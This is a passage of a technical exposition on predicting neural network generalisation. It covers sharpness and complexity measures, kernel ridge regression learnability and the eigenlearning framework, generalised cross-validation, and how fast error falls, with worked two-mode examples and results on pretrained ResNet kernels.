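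In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of measures, one of sharpness and one of complexity, without combining them into one number. They predicted that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another would have a smaller generalisation gap, and counted how often this was false. The best pairs were wrong 2% to 7% of the time in collections that mixed architectures, optimisers or datasets. Sharpness worked much better when measured at a large scale than at the minimum. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, with the weight norm as the complexity measure, the share of wrong predictions fell from 49.5% to 3.4% when they replaced the curvature at the minimum with the average rise in loss under noise of half each weight's size.

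The complexity measure that worked best across settings was the function norm, the overall size of the network's scores on a fixed set of inputs after centring them. It doesn't depend on how the weights represent the function. But Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, not in error rate. With cross-entropy, a network with larger scores has a larger loss on each mistake, so the function norm could track this gap even among networks that make the same number of mistakes. The method also fails for a wide residual network without batch normalisation, where the same pair was wrong 31% of the time.

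Other recent results also depend on the setting:

- Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, found that success on clean CIFAR-10 images doesn't reliably carry over to corrupted ones.
- With mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, sharpness correlated negatively with the gap in image models fine-tuned on ImageNet, according to *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026).
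- In language models, the correlations of measures based on activations and gradients vary widely between datasets, as *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports.
- *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) finds that an estimate from classical statistics correlates well with the gap only when there are many more weights than examples, where networks behave most like kernel machines.

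### How each part of the target is learned

For kernel machines, theory can predict the test error itself instead of a ranking. Suppose we fit kernel ridge regression with penalty λ‖f‖² to labels yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) plus noise of variance σ². The eigenfunctions φⱼ of the kernel's integral operator, called modes, have eigenvalues μⱼ. The modes are orthogonal and have mean square 1, so we can write the target as f* = Σⱼ vⱼφⱼ, where vⱼ² is the target's power in mode j. The expected test error depends only on μⱼ, vⱼ², n, λ and σ².

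Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan derived the formula for modern kernels in 2020, using the replica method from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give a simpler derivation. In outline:

1. Suppose that the target is φⱼ alone, and let p be the vector of its values at the training inputs. Then K + nλI = μⱼppᵀ + M, where M contains the ridge and all the other modes. The learned function's coefficient on φⱼ is μⱼpᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹p. The Sherman–Morrison formula for inverting such a sum turns this into μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ), with 1/κ = pᵀM⁻¹p.
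2. If the entries of p behave like independent Gaussian draws that are unrelated to M, then pᵀM⁻¹p is close to trace(M⁻¹). One mode out of many hardly affects this trace, so all modes share almost the same κ, and 1/κ ≈ trace((K + nλI)⁻¹).
3. The coefficient ℒⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ) is the learnability of mode j. It lies between 0, when μⱼ is far below κ, and 1, when μⱼ is far above it.
4. Taking the trace of the identity I = K(K + nλI)⁻¹ + nλ(K + nλI)⁻¹ gives

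n = Σⱼ ℒⱼ + nλ/κ,

and this equation determines κ. The sum of the learnabilities is the effective dimension N(κ) from kernel ridge regression. With no ridge it equals n, so each training example supplies one unit of learnability and the modes compete for it. Simon and colleagues prove that this total is exact for every training set on which K is invertible. No kernel can therefore be good at learning every target.

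The learnabilities give the average prediction. Differentiating them with respect to the eigenvalues gives the fluctuations between training sets, and together these yield

expected test error = E₀ · (Σⱼ (1 − ℒⱼ)²vⱼ² + σ²), where E₀ = n/(n − Σⱼ ℒⱼ²).

The sum is the part of the target that the machine fails to learn on average, and E₀ is the factor by which overfitting multiplies the error. According to *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), a target with more of its power in the leading modes has a lower relative error at every n.

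A kernel with no preferred direction needs very many examples to learn the parity of d signs, meaning whether the number of positive signs is even or odd. Simon and colleagues show that for odd d, its squared error after n training examples is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². At d = 21, reducing the error to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

### Two modes and one example

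For a kernel with only two modes, μ₁ = 0.9 and μ₂ = 0.1, and one training example without noise or ridge, the two learnabilities must add up to 1. This gives κ = √(μ₁μ₂) = 0.3, so ℒ₁ = 0.75 and ℒ₂ = 0.25. The overfitting factor is E₀ = 1/(1 − 0.5625 − 0.0625) = 2.67.

- If the target is φ₁, the expected error is 2.67 × 0.25² = 0.17.
- If the target is φ₂, the expected error is 2.67 × 0.75² = 1.5.

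For the second target, training on one example gives a larger error than always predicting 0, which has an error of 1. The machine wrongly attributes the φ₂ signal to φ₁, the mode that its kernel favours. If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent Gaussian variables, directly averaging over the training example gives exactly the same errors, 1/6 and 3/2.

With two examples and no ridge, both learnabilities are 1, so the machine learns any noiseless target perfectly. But E₀ is infinite, so even slight label noise makes the expected error infinite. This divergence is the peak in double descent. A ridge of λ = 0.03 gives κ = 0.1, lowers the learnabilities to 0.9 and 0.5, and reduces E₀ to 2.1.

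With a large ridge, κ is close to λ and extra data hardly help. Early stopping has a similar effect. Simon and colleagues use this to explain the "deep bootstrap", the finding that a network's error after a given number of training steps barely depends on the size of the training set, as long as the network hasn't yet fitted that set.

### Estimating the error from the training data

The formula requires μⱼ and vⱼ, which nobody knows for real data. The same theory implies that the training error is (λ/κ)² times the test error, and the training data determine κ through trace((K + nλI)⁻¹). With λ = 0.03 and κ = 0.1, a training error of 0.01 therefore predicts a test error of 0.11. Writing out both factors gives

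predicted test error = n · yᵀ(K + nλI)⁻²y / (trace (K + nλI)⁻¹)².

This estimate is generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Peter Craven and Grace Wahba introduced in 1978. Like the norm bounds, its numerator becomes large when the labels have components along eigenvectors with tiny eigenvalues, but its denominator grows too. For random ±1 labels, its average is at least 1, the error of always predicting 0, so it passes the random-label test.

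In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested GCV on kernels from residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, most of them pretrained on ImageNet. They computed the tangent kernel at each network's actual weights and used it for regression on other image datasets. Over 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true squared error, in both relative and absolute terms. GCV's correlation with the true error was between 0.979 and 0.999 on five datasets. An estimate based on the norm, √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) when there is no ridge, had correlations between −0.48 and −0.79, and it increased with n while the error fell. An estimate based only on the eigenvalues had correlations from 0.08 to 0.98, even with its two free parameters fitted to the true errors.

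### How fast the error falls

If the target's power vⱼ² falls like j^(−1−α), a machine with n examples learns roughly the first n modes and misses a total power of order n^(−α). The error should then fall at this rate when α is small. Wei and colleagues estimated α in two parts from the training data. They estimated the exponent γ in μⱼ ≈ j^(−1−γ) from the growth of trace(K⁻¹) with n, and the target's alignment with the modes from the growth of yᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y. The last column of the table assumes that the measured rate continues.

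| Dataset and network | Starting weights | γ | Predicted α | Measured α | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | random | 0.657 | 0.195 | 0.166 | 65 times as much |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | pretrained | 0.353 | 0.204 | 0.188 | 40 times |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | random | 0.535 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 130,000 times |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | pretrained | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.162 | 72 times |
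| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | random | 0.482 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 3 × 10²¹ times |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | pretrained | 0.257 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 270 times |

Pretraining makes the eigenvalues decay more slowly, which increases the effective dimension and by itself would tend to increase the error. But pretraining also moves the target's power into the leading modes, and this effect is stronger. Eigenvalues alone therefore can't explain why pretraining helps.

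Slow eigenvalue decay also reduces the test error caused by fitting noise. For eigenvalues of the form j^(−1−γ) and no ridge, E₀ is about 1 + γ when n is large. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 kernel, interpolating noisy labels would therefore add only about 26% of the noise variance to the best possible error, however much the norm grows. This could be why the interpolating kernel machines of Belkin and colleagues did so well on noisy labels.

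These rates describe kernel regression, and a trained network's error may fall at a different rate even though the kernel accounts for most of the network's accuracy. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, regression with the pretrained kernel had a test error of 19.0%, compared with 15.9% for fine-tuning the whole network and 33.9% for regression on its last layer. On CIFAR-10 the errors were 6.7%, 4.3% and 14.0%. Simon and colleagues compared the formulas with trained networks on synthetic data and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks of width 500 agreed well with the predictions, and in one experiment networks as narrow as 20 neurons per layer did too.

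### When the formulas fail

The derivation assumes that the modes behave like independent Gaussian variables, but real features may not. Suppose the two modes in the example above are instead independent random signs, with the same eigenvalues and one training example. The learnabilities still add up to 1, but they are now 0.9 and 0.1. The error for the target φ₁ is 0.02, about an eighth of the predicted 0.17. Such differences tend to average out with many modes and examples, and the experiments suggest that this happens for image data.

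Wei and colleagues prove that GCV is accurate if the kernel matrix obeys a law from random matrix theory, but no one can check this condition directly for a real dataset. Their error term is of order 1/(λ√n), so the theorem guarantees little for kernel machines with almost no ridge. In the experiments, too, the predictions were least accurate at small nλ. The theory also concerns squared error, which doesn't determine how many images a classifier gets wrong.

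GCV can also fail badly if the kernel depends on the labels used for regression. Suppose a network f has memorised random ±1 labels and the kernel is k(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′). Regression with a small ridge reproduces f, and GCV predicts an error close to 0, although f does no better than chance on new inputs. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem because their networks had learned from ImageNet rather than the regression datasets.

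For the same reason, the formulas don't explain how a network comes to have a good kernel. They show that ImageNet training produces a kernel whose leading modes suit other image tasks, but they take that kernel as given. Explaining where it comes from would take a theory of how the kernel changes during training.
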